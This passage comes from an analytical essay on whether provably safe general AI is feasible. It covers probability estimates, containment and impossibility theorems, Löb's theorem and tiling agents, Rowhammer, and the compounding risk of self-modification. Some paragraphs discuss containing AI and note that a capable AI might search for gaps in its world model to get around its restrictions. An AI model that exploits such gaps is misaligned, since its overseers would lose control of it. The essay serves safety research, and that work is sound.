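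If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the organisation's chance of bringing about success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. So someone can give MIRI a 1 per cent chance while thinking the goal has an even chance of being feasible. Someone else might choose 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4, which also multiply to 0.01, but with feasibility ten times less likely. A figure for one organisation therefore sets only a minimum for feasibility, since a product of probabilities cannot be larger than any of them. Soares's "above 1 per cent" commits him to a probability above 1 per cent that AI that is easy to align is feasible, but such AI need not come with a proof of safety.

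One critic compared MIRI's plans to founding an institute in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The comparison is good, but it does not make the goal look infeasible, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. The institute would probably have closed long before then.

In his comment about *PASCAL'S WAGER*, Yudkowsky also examined a calculation from a recorded talk. The speaker gave an 80 per cent probability that people eventually build AI, 80 per cent that AI without safeguards kills everyone, 40 per cent that people manage to provide safeguards, and 30 per cent that current work is the reason they manage. The product is just under 8 per cent, which the speaker gave as 7. Only the 40 per cent bears on feasibility, and it covers both whether safeguards are possible and whether somebody succeeds in providing them. Yudkowsky criticised the other three figures and wrote "No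 comment" beside the 40 per cent.

He thought the 30 per cent was arguably too low, because even if MIRI collapsed and others succeeded, their work would probably have had something to do with MIRI. A critic objected that a connection to MIRI was not enough. For the calculation to work, people would have to survive if donors funded MIRI and die if donors did not. If the eventual builders first read about the problem in a MIRI paper but would have come across it elsewhere a year later, MIRI would have contributed to their success without being necessary for it.

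### Shulman's doubts

Carl Shulman, who was then a research fellow at MIRI, objected to a pair of views that Furcas held. Furcas thought that AI would probably destroy humanity, but that if it did not, there was a good chance, maybe 50 per cent, that MIRI's work would have been valuable. Shulman took this as a claim that MIRI would have made the difference, and gave several reasons for disagreeing:

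- People can restrain an AI that is not vastly superhuman, much as they restrain each other from crime. They can also alter its desires, test copies of it and read its internal states.
- If 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under fifty years, then a few hundred AIs of modest ability, running 1,200 times faster, could do so in under a month.
- These AIs could also improve the controls on themselves step by step, while humans checked the work.
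- If a small group could solve the problem in decades, a large part of the AI profession could do it much faster, and would be more likely to try as general AI came visibly closer.
- Better forecasting, better government or enhanced human intelligence might make everything easier.

Almost all of these make it more likely that somebody succeeds but less likely that MIRI is the reason. Shulman's doubts about "medium" were therefore mostly about MIRI's contribution, and he thought humanity would probably survive AI. He pointed out that most laboratories working on malaria vaccines will not invent one, but their work is still worth funding.

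His argument about fast AI workers is probably the best reason in Hurford's thread to think that a safety proof is feasible in practice. At 1,200 times human speed, fifty years of thinking takes about fifteen days. Wei Dai, another regular on LessWrong, replied that the hard part is philosophy, and that a powerful AI might be bad at it. He also doubted that people could supervise fifty years of work in a month. Shulman suggested giving the AIs small tasks, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma, and having them check one another. A proof checker can confirm a proof without anyone trusting the AI that wrote it, so this answers the worry about supervising the derivation. Dai's worry about philosophy remains, because the philosophy is in the specification, which a proof checker takes as given.

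Shulman's argument also has a timing problem. If the AI workers are themselves general, then unproven general AI is already in use before they find the proof. In that case, the argument supports feasibility in practice but not feasibility in time. It supports both only if the workers can be good enough at mathematics and philosophy to find the proof without being general.

Shulman also had doubts about MIRI itself. It was tiny compared with AI research and the world's governments, AI might be too far off for MIRI's work to matter, its approach might prove irrelevant, and others might have done the same work anyway. Its research might even speed up dangerous AI. He thought MIRI had reduced the risk of catastrophe, but by less than 10 percentage points.

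### Judging people by their record

Much of the thread was about whether Yudkowsky's past successes should raise the estimate. He objected to critics who put him in a reference class, a set of past cases for comparison, and concluded that people like him do not succeed at things like this. He said the same critics would have ruled out Apple and Google, as well as his own plan to write the world's most popular Harry Potter fan fiction and use it to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad medallists.

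Shulman denied that statistics would have ruled out Apple. He argued that data on start-ups, combined with the opinions of good investors, would have given it a medium chance of doing well and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. He also objected that Yudkowsky had chosen his examples after the fact, and that Yudkowsky's own record included failures, among them some commercial software and an early plan to build a non-Friendly AI before a nanotechnology war he expected by 2015. Shulman would raise his opinion of someone who kept succeeding, but he thought that even a researcher as productive as Einstein or von Neumann would not have a high chance of achieving Friendly AI.

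Yudkowsky and Shulman never agreed on a test of Shulman's method. Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive achievement that would prove it wrong. Shulman offered to let a jury of AI researchers judge the output of MIRI's workshops, but Yudkowsky thought academics were bad judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence.

The dispute has very little to do with feasibility. A talented team is more likely to find a proof if one exists, and to find it first, but its talent does not affect whether one exists. A good record could at most justify giving more weight to the team's own opinion about feasibility, and Shulman wanted evidence of accurate predictions before doing so.

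### How widely the guesses vary

LessWrong readers have also offered their own figures for the chance of achieving Friendly AI, usually with a sentence of explanation or less.

| Probability | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Exactly zero | Nobody knows what "friendly" means |
| Under 10% | AI is advancing too fast, and MIRI has no code to experiment with |
| 25%, if there is superintelligence | Mostly gut feeling |
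| 50% | People understand the problem too poorly to say more |
| 75%, if there is smarter-than-human AI | It will not be very hard to give a machine one's intentions |
| 100%, if the world economy grows for another century | None (apparently a joke) |

These are a handful of volunteers' guesses, so averaging them would be pointless. They also concern different events. Two are conditional on superhuman AI arriving, and under most of them an AI that turned out well by luck, without proof, would count as a success. One participant said that most of his hope came from the possibility that Friendly AI is quite easy and the usual worries are unrealistic, which gives little reason to expect a safety proof.

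Even so, wording alone can't explain differences this large. Moving from 10 per cent to 75 per cent means raising the odds from 1:9 to 3:1, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27. Nobody in the discussion claimed to have evidence that strong, so most of the disagreement must come from people's different priors.

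## What impossibility theorems rule out

If somebody proved that no general AI can have a safety proof, the probability of building a provably safe one would be zero, whatever prior anyone had started with. Some people think existing results come close to such a proof. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, draws on several fields to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

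A theorem could settle the question only if it covered every program that counts as a general AI. The results people usually cite are weaker.

### One checker for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input.

Suppose somebody had written such a checker, called Halts. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halts to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is yes and stops if it is no. When the programmer runs Contrary on its own text, Contrary does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

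In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability result from halting to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a page, which anyone can check.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can compute a perfect containment strategy, meaning one that blocks a program when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. The proof takes an arbitrary program T and input I, and builds a larger program called HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who could decide whether an arbitrary program is harmful could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing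 had proved impossible.

Two short programs show what this leaves open. Suppose the safety requirement at a chemical plant is that a program never opens a certain valve. Here is the first program:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if n × (n + 1) is odd, open the valve
```

And here is the second:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, open the valve
```

Both programs run forever unless the valve opens, so the plant could never confirm by testing that either is safe. The first can still be proved safe. It opens the valve only if it finds two consecutive whole numbers whose product is odd, and one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so their product is always even. The second is safe only if every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since the eighteenth century. Rice's theorem means that any checker will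 fail on some programs, but it doesn't invalidate the proof about the first program, so the plant can use that program.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, made the same objection with an analogy. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

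Alfonseca and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They added the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and can therefore run any program. They also assumed that it takes the state of the world as input and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They reasoned that if such a machine might run any program, proving it safe means proving every program safe.

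Assuming that a general AI can run any program is not enough to show that its safety is undecidable. A machine that faithfully runs every program it receives, including harmful ones, is plainly unsafe, because anyone could send it a program that harms people. Its safety is therefore decidable, even though nobody can compute the full list of inputs that would make it cause harm. A machine can also run any program without carrying out that program's actions. A teaching website might let pupils run any program in an environment that has no instruction for opening a valve, and the proof that the environment never opens the valve would take one line. CSER also pointed out that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose which ones to work through and have reasons for their choices.

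Alfonseca and colleagues also had a practical objection. Engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions. This may be right, but their theorem does not settle the old question of whether any design is both general and easy to reason about.

They acknowledged that approximate solutions exist, but said that people would at best have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. However, all of those errors can be false alarms. A checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety, and rejects everything else, never approves a harmful one. It would reject the second valve program, perhaps wrongly, but the plant would lose only the use of an unusual program.

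Alfonseca and his co-authors' best evidence about difficulty is the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is the Turing machine, among all those with a given number of internal states, that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five states, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 of the five-state machines run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof. It confirmed that the champion is a machine two researchers had found in 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. People had solved a hard case of an undecidable problem, but it took 35 years, and the machines were tiny compared with any AI. The comparison still exaggerates the difficulty for AI designers, because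 the busy beaver researchers had to settle every five-state machine, including the hardest.

Alfonseca went further than the theorem, arguing that full control of human-level general AI will also be impossible because such systems would be equivalent to people, and nobody can control a person in all circumstances (reported in Yuan, 2021). But full control is a stricter requirement than meeting a safety specification, and nobody designed people to be predictable.

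Strictly speaking, the halting problem does not arise for a real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input has 2^1000 possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without halting, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. But 2^1000 is about 10^301, which is far too many steps to run. In practice, designers avoid the limits of Rice's theorem by choosing a program whose properties they can prove.

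### Powerful predictors

That choice would help little if no powerful program could be analyzed. Shane Legg's theorem about prediction comes closest to proving that powerful programs can't be analyzed, and Ricón based part of his case against provable friendliness on it.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considered programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

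Legg first proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor expects, so it gets every digit wrong. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can produce this sequence, because it needs only the predictor and an instruction to flip each digit. A predictor with a complexity of 500 bits therefore fails completely on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 500 bits. Legg also showed that predictors able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n exist, and that they need not be much more complex than n.

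His second theorem is about proof. In any given formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference), there is a limit m such that, for every n above m, nobody can prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. The argument goes like this:

1. Choose n, and write a program that goes through every proof in the formal system until it finds one showing that some predictor learns all sequences up to n. The program then prints that predictor.
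2. This search program is short. It contains the axioms, the search routine and the number n, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a little.
3. If the search ever succeeds, the search program is itself a short description of the predictor it prints.
4. By the first theorem, a predictor that powerful has no description much shorter than n bits.
5. So for large n the search never succeeds, and there is no such proof to find.

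Suppose the axioms, the search routine and the other fixed costs take 900 bits, and writing down the number 1,000 takes about 20 more. A successful search at n = 1,000 would then describe in 920 bits something that needs 1,000, which is a contradiction. Legg estimated that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. That is 125 bytes, the length of a short text message, so the limit is low.

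He concluded that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He concluded the same about agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. Sinick made a similar point about bridges.

However, a general AI does not need the predictive power that Legg showed cannot be proved. The sequences that cause the difficulty take an enormous number of steps to compute. Legg showed that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. For the 300th digit, that limit is about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The predictor is far too slow to use, but it provably learns any sequence that a person or a practical machine could ever generate. His impossibility theorem therefore does not rule out a proof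 that some system predicts everything a general AI would have to predict.

The result also concerns proofs that an AI is powerful, not proofs that it is safe. The reader of Ricón's blog who suggested proving only that an AI is safe if it is powerful was relying on this difference. Such a conditional theorem would have the form: for every predictor p, if p can learn all sequences up to complexity n, then a system built around p meets the specification S. Proving this doesn't require showing that any particular p is that powerful.

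Sometimes the condition is unnecessary. Suppose the maker of the heater from the earlier example adds a very capable weather forecaster, which nobody understands, to recommend when to warm the room. The control program still runs the heater only when the sensor reads below 24 °C. The original proof doesn't depend on the forecaster, so it still guarantees that the room stays at or below 25 °C, however good or bad the forecasts are.

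The reply is weaker when safety depends on good prediction. An AI that relies on foreseeing the consequences of its actions to avoid harming people may harm them if its forecasts are poor, even if its specification is good. A conditional theorem about this AI has to assume that its forecasts are good enough, and by Legg's result there may be no proof of that if "good enough" is defined too ambitiously. That assumption would then remain in doubt, and people would have to test it.

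Nobody has extended Legg's argument about power to cover safety. On Nintil, Ricón suggested that a similar proof might show that provably Friendly AI is impossible. He reported that Legg once thought he had a sketch of such a proof, but that it turned out not to be solid.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

A proof about one fixed program does not automatically cover the programs that replace it. An AI that rewrites itself has to check each new version, and the obvious way to do this conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

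Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement that T proves φ. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true"), then T proves φ. So T can prove that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only if it can also prove φ.

To derive the theorem, suppose that T proves □φ → φ. We can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a statement ψ that T proves is equivalent to □ψ → φ.

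1. If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because T can confirm that any proof it contains exists. So T proves φ. This reasoning can itself be carried out in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Together with the supposition, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But that is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. T therefore also proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

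Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling agents paper is about agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, compares the resulting series of agents to the repeating pattern of tiles on a floor. Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving in the formal theory T that the action is safe, and is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

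1. Building the successor is an action, so the parent first has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The parent cannot check those actions one by one, because a faster or cleverer successor will find actions that the parent has not thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made it a requirement that trust must not depend on predicting the successor's choices.
3. The parent does know that the successor will take an action only after finding a proof in T that it is safe.
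4. To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, the parent needs to prove, for each possible action a, that if T proves a to be safe then a is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about an action only if it also proves that the action is safe. If T proved it about every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir.
6. So a parent that relies on T alone cannot approve the successor, even if the successor would in fact never do any harm.

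MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. It is an obstacle to one way of giving approval, and people have found several others.

The simplest workaround is to start with a stronger parent. T₁ is T with the added axiom that T's proofs about safety are correct, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor using T₄, which can approve one using T₃, until the chain reaches an agent using plain T, which has no weaker system in the sequence to approve. An AI that started at level 1,000,000 could make the million changes in Yudkowsky's old example, so the limit is less severe than it looks. The drawback is that each version accepts fewer proofs than the one before it, even though the AI is supposed to be improving itself. A MIRI researcher later constructed an endless descending sequence of sound systems, each able to prove the next consistent. That chain has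 no last member, but each system is still weaker than its parent.

Another method, parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed level with an unknown number, κ. According to a discussion under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the agents never learn anything about κ, so no agent far down the chain discovers that it is too small, and each can approve successors of its own kind. But in one formalisation the agents' mathematical strength still declines. The method suits agents that accept any action they can prove good enough, and it extends to agents that accept provable improvements on a fallback plan. It does not yet cover agents that look for the best available action.

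The parent could also keep control and recheck every proof its successor finds. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because once the parent has seen a particular proof in T, it can accept the conclusion directly. But then the successor can act only as fast as the parent can check its proofs. Designers might instead forbid changes to the part of the AI that checks proofs and let everything else improve. That rules out some kinds of self-improvement, and someone has to justify the fixed part from outside the system.

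A mathematician who assumes that an agent's proof system, T, is sound can prove things about the agent that it could not prove for itself. So Löb's theorem does not rule out a human proof that a particular AI is safe, or any proof about an AI that does not rewrite itself. The difficulty arises when an AI has to approve its own replacements in advance, using nothing stronger than its own proof system.

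Limited memory does not remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

### Agents that weigh probabilities

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that agents with degrees of belief might trust their successors more easily, but he did not prove that they would. In 2025 Demski and colleagues sketched some first results using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have committed to before learning what situation it was in.

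One simple result about self-modification covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every observation it might ever make. The result assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on what happens inside the agent. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes only a few lines, but no real agent could choose its whole policy in a single calculation. The proof also doesn't require the agent to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

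An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic but can settle for a worse outcome. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into one that plans all its choices together. Demski and his co-authors could rule this out by assuming that there are no such coordination problems, but they were unhappy with that solution, which they described as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" by the agent that its own decisions are good.

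They therefore tried narrower assumptions. A self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also expect that leaving a choice to its later self will turn out at least as well as forcing any particular choice now, an assumption they call faith in joint argmax. This comes closer to real trust, but it assumes that the agent already expects its later self to choose well.

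A follow-up, Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, covers the case where that opinion is only approximately right. If the agent loses at most ε by mispredicting its later choice, no self-modification looks better by more than ε, so the error does not grow at this step of the argument. But the agent could still make a change that seems slightly better, and the result does not guarantee that the agent's properties will last. That guarantee would require ε to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all available modifications at once.

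In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had to leave the probabilistic case open. Researchers no longer have to work around Löb's theorem in every design, but the designs that avoid the problem rely on assumptions that nobody has shown to be true of a working AI.

### A true theorem about the wrong chip

The theorems so far limit what people can prove. A physical machine can also violate its specification despite a correct proof, and computer memory is a clear example.

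Suppose an operating system keeps a password in memory cell 2, and its maker wants to show that a visiting program cannot change it. The specification is that cell 2 keeps its value. The program's description shows that it writes only to cells 1 and 3. The world model is that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Cell 2 therefore keeps its value.

In a real chip, each cell stores its bit as a tiny electric charge, and the cells are packed very close together. In a Rowhammer attack, an attacker rapidly and repeatedly changes cells 1 and 3, which can disturb the charge in cell 2 until its value flips. The program never writes to cell 2, as the maker proved, and the derivation contains no mistake. But it relies on the false assumption that a cell changes only when a program writes to it.

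The maker can repair the proof by revising the world model. The new model might be that a cell keeps its value as long as its neighbours change fewer than N times between refreshes of the charge. The maker adds a counter that stops programs before they reach N, and proves the specification again. This proof is better, but it has the same weakness, because the new model may leave out some other physical effect. Engineers can fix each gap once someone finds it, but they cannot prove that no gaps remain, because that would take a proof that their description of the physical world is complete.

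Ordinary programs would rarely hammer two cells this way by accident. Somebody found the attack by looking for a case the model did not cover. A very capable AI with a reason to get around its restrictions could search for such cases too, so a small gap in the world model may matter much more than it would with a heater.

The Rowhammer example comes from *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page's answer is "No", and it adds that a literal proof that an artificial superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. Yudkowsky had earlier hoped for proof, but this claim concerns only a proof about the real world that rests on no assumptions, which nobody can have even for a heater. Rowhammer does not rule out a proof that states its assumptions, though it does show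 that δ, the chance that one of them is false, stays above zero however good the mathematics is.

### Errors in the proof or in the definition

Wei Dai had a related fear that somebody would prove an AI design safe, and that the proof, or the formal definition of safety it used, would then turn out to be wrong. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he wrote that both kinds of mistake are common in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to write such proofs and definitions. He expected a proof of friendliness to be harder and more error-prone, probably by a large margin, and thought there would not be decades to refine the methods.

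The two mistakes require different remedies. If researchers write a proof in a form that software can check, the software can catch an error like the one in Boldyreva's signature scheme. No comparable software exists for checking whether a definition covers the right threats. A proof checker would have accepted Rabin's theorem, but Rivest's attack would still have worked because the formal requirements did not cover it. Cryptographers improved their definitions largely because attackers kept breaking schemes that had met the old ones. With a powerful AI, the first failure might leave no one able to correct the definition and try again.

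Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought Dai's comment understated the danger. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90 per cent even if the Singularity Institute had a formal argument for its AI's friendliness and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. The programmers might have failed to express their values correctly, or might not have seen that those values were catastrophic. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. Karnofsky said he had no tight argument for his figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way.

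Karnofsky grants the institute its argument and asks what would happen next, so his figure is not an estimate that provable safety is infeasible. In terms of the earlier bound, he sets δ above 0.9. Someone could agree with him completely and still think researchers will probably produce a proof that meets some formal definition of safety, because his doubts are about the definition. But success should require an adequate specification and realistic assumptions, and by that standard his doubts count against feasibility in practice.

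He and Dai were arguing from a pattern of past mistakes in cryptography, a neighbouring field, not from a theorem. Their evidence is most relevant to whether provably safe general AI can be built in time, because cryptography took decades of public failure to correct such mistakes.

### What the results exclude

An impossibility theorem often excludes only the strictest version of a goal. For example, cryptographers proved one strong form of program obfuscation impossible and later achieved a weaker one. None of the theorems above covers every general AI, so none of them justifies a probability of zero, even for the claim about what is possible in principle. They do rule out some approaches, which makes the other two claims harder to satisfy.

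| Result | Feasible in principle | Feasible in practice | Feasible in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, and its use by Alfonseca and colleagues | Still open, since particular programs can have safety proofs | No checker works for every program, so designers must choose one that they can reason about | Bad news for anyone who builds first and looks for a proof afterwards |
| Legg's theorems | Excludes proofs of extreme predictive power, but not proofs of safety | The most powerful predictors are complex, which makes them harder to analyse | Favours builders who experiment and do not wait for a proof |
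| Löb's theorem | Excludes one kind of self-approval, but not proofs by outsiders | Self-rewriting designs need workarounds, each with a cost | Adds work that the builders of unproven AI can skip |
| Rowhammer | Excludes a proof about a physical machine that rests on no assumptions | The world model has to include the hardware and may have unknown gaps | Finding the gaps takes time and determined attackers |
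| Dai's warning | No effect | Software can check the derivation, but not the definition of safety | The largest effect, since definitions have improved only over decades |

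## The view that proof is the wrong standard

Some people think it matters little whether anyone can find a full safety proof, because a general AI can be safe without one or because other approaches are more likely to work. Someone who holds this view can assign any probability to provably safe AI being possible.

### Better odds without a guarantee

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source project OpenCog, was a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute. He could find no clear argument for the institute's view that unproven general AI would be disastrous, so he put one together himself in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). In his version, if somebody builds an advanced AI without a provably Friendly architecture, it will probably improve itself very quickly and probably become one of the many possible minds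 that have no use for humans. He thought this made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, said they would love to be proven wrong but believed that nobody could achieve a guarantee. A proof would probably need big advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise morality. If the proof depended on the physical environment, it would need a formal description of that too, and we have no complete theory of physics.

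They aimed instead for AI that is "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. Among other things, they suggested teaching the AI ethics in stages, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also recommended building advanced AI sooner, before less scrupulous developers have enough infrastructure to rush ahead. All this is sensible if the measures work, but they had no evidence that the measures would make AI more likely than not to be Friendly.

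Goertzel was much more hopeful about a narrower proof. His paper *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) describes a self-improving AI with a few fixed parts. One of them, the goal evaluator, stays outside the rest of the system and scores possible futures. The AI can rewrite the program that governs its actions, but it always chooses the version that it predicts will score best. Goertzel thought one could very likely prove that the AI would keep pursuing its original goals, if keeping this structure was one of them. The proof would assume that the evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. He later called the theorems he had sketched "pretty weak".

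Goertzel did not think a proof that an AI keeps its goals would guarantee a good outcome. As an extreme case, he imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. Building an AI that intelligent would then bring about a catastrophe even if its goals were provably good. More realistically, he expected the hardest problem to be keeping the evaluator's judgements faithful to the spirit of the original goals as the world changed. He could therefore consistently assign a high probability to proving that an AI keeps its goals and almost none to guaranteeing that it benefits people.

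### Karnofsky's alternative

Karnofsky thought a bad outcome was more than 90 per cent likely even if a hundred experts had checked the argument for an AI's friendliness. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes his conclusion that Friendliness theory could reduce the danger only to a limited extent. He saw more promise in building tools, which work out answers or plans for people to use, than in building agents, which act on their own. He believed that tools were safer than even agents built with the best theory anyone could reasonably hope for, and that the Singularity Institute was increasing the risk by concentrating on agents.

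One reader replied that even a dedicated team might fail, but that not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. This answer works only if there is no third option, and the reader recognised that Karnofsky's objection therefore depended on whether tools were a real alternative. Other readers worried that a failed attempt at Friendliness could be worse than no attempt, because an AI with almost the right values might keep people alive in terrible conditions, whereas an indifferent one would kill them.

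In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said he had never claimed that proving self-modification stable would guarantee safety. He wrote that an AI with such a proof might work, but that having no proofs at all guaranteed doom. His case for proof therefore depended more on his low opinion of the alternatives than on the merits of proof itself.

### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky's main reason was the one that had led him to theorems in the first place. If each change an AI makes to itself has an independent chance ε of ruining its goals, the chance of at least one ruinous change in N changes is

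1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nε)

In Yudkowsky's original example of a million changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. He later spoke of a billion changes, and at the same error rate the chance that the goals survive them all is about 1 in 10^434. To keep the total risk down to 1 per cent, the risk from each change would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Testers would need some 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, and the trials would have to resemble the changes the AI will really make.

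He went too far, though, in saying that any independent chance of failure adds up to near-certainty. This is true if the chance stays the same with each change, but not if it falls fast enough. The total risk can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, and that sum can be small even over endless changes, as in Sinick's example of risks that shrink tenfold each time. Some risks fall too slowly to avoid near-certain failure, as the table shows. Here i is the number of the change, so the tenth has i = 10.

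| Risk at change i | Failure within a million changes | Within a billion | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million every time | 63% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by i | 13% | 19% | 100% |
| 1% divided by i² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A reader commenting on Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala's post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) suggested that the risk might fall quickly if the AI, as it became more capable, used its extra computing power to check each change more carefully. But the reader added that something would have to lead the AI to adopt this strategy, and that a badly designed AI might accept a small fixed risk to save effort.

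The same reader doubted that the risks were independent. A design either has a flaw in the way it checks changes or it doesn't. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, and a sound design never fails, the total risk is at most 5 per cent over any number of changes. Watching the first few changes go well is some evidence against a large flaw, but very little against a small one. A flaw that ruins one change in a million would almost always cause no trouble in the first ten.

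Steinhardt, who had more faith in statistical guarantees than Yudkowsky did, proposed using this dependence. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how healthy the AI is, with 0 meaning a catastrophe from which it never recovers. If the expected score after each change is at least as high as the score before it, then an AI that starts at 0.95 has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, however many changes it makes. The expected score never falls below 0.95, and since the score cannot exceed 1, it must be above 0 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Mathematicians call such a process a submartingale. Another participant objected that this mostly restates the problem, since nobody had said what the score would measure or how to stop it from falling on average. Yudkowsky could not see where the statistical guarantees for each step would come from.

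An AI that never rewrites itself would avoid the problem, so some readers asked why anyone would let an AI rewrite itself. Others answered that a capable enough AI could write a different program and run that instead.

The arithmetic is a strong argument against letting an AI modify itself indefinitely with a constant risk of error in each change. It doesn't show that the remedy has to be a proof, and it gives no support to demanding a proof that the AI will be good for the world. Yudkowsky was asking for a way to stop errors from accumulating, and thought computer chips were predictable enough to make exact methods possible.

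### When the proof route wins

Fox and Sotala accepted that the Singularity Institute should work on Friendliness theory, but also wanted a fallback. They argued that developers who don't need a proof will probably finish first, and that even a provable design will involve compromises when somebody turns it into working software. They preferred a 40 per cent chance of something 40 per cent safe to a 10 per cent chance of complete safety.

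If people survive only when the chosen approach is ready and also works, the chances of survival are:

- proof: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10
- fallback: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The fallback is better by 6 percentage points. More generally, let p be the chance of having a proved system in time, s the chance that it is safe once people have it, and F the chance that the fallback is both ready and safe. The proof route is better when p × s > F, or p > F ÷ s. If a proved system is certain to be safe, s is 1 and the threshold for p is 16 per cent. This threshold changes a lot if the fallback is better or worse than Fox and Sotala supposed.

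| Fallback | Ready in time | Safe if ready | Proof wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Sotala's | 40% | 40% | 16% |
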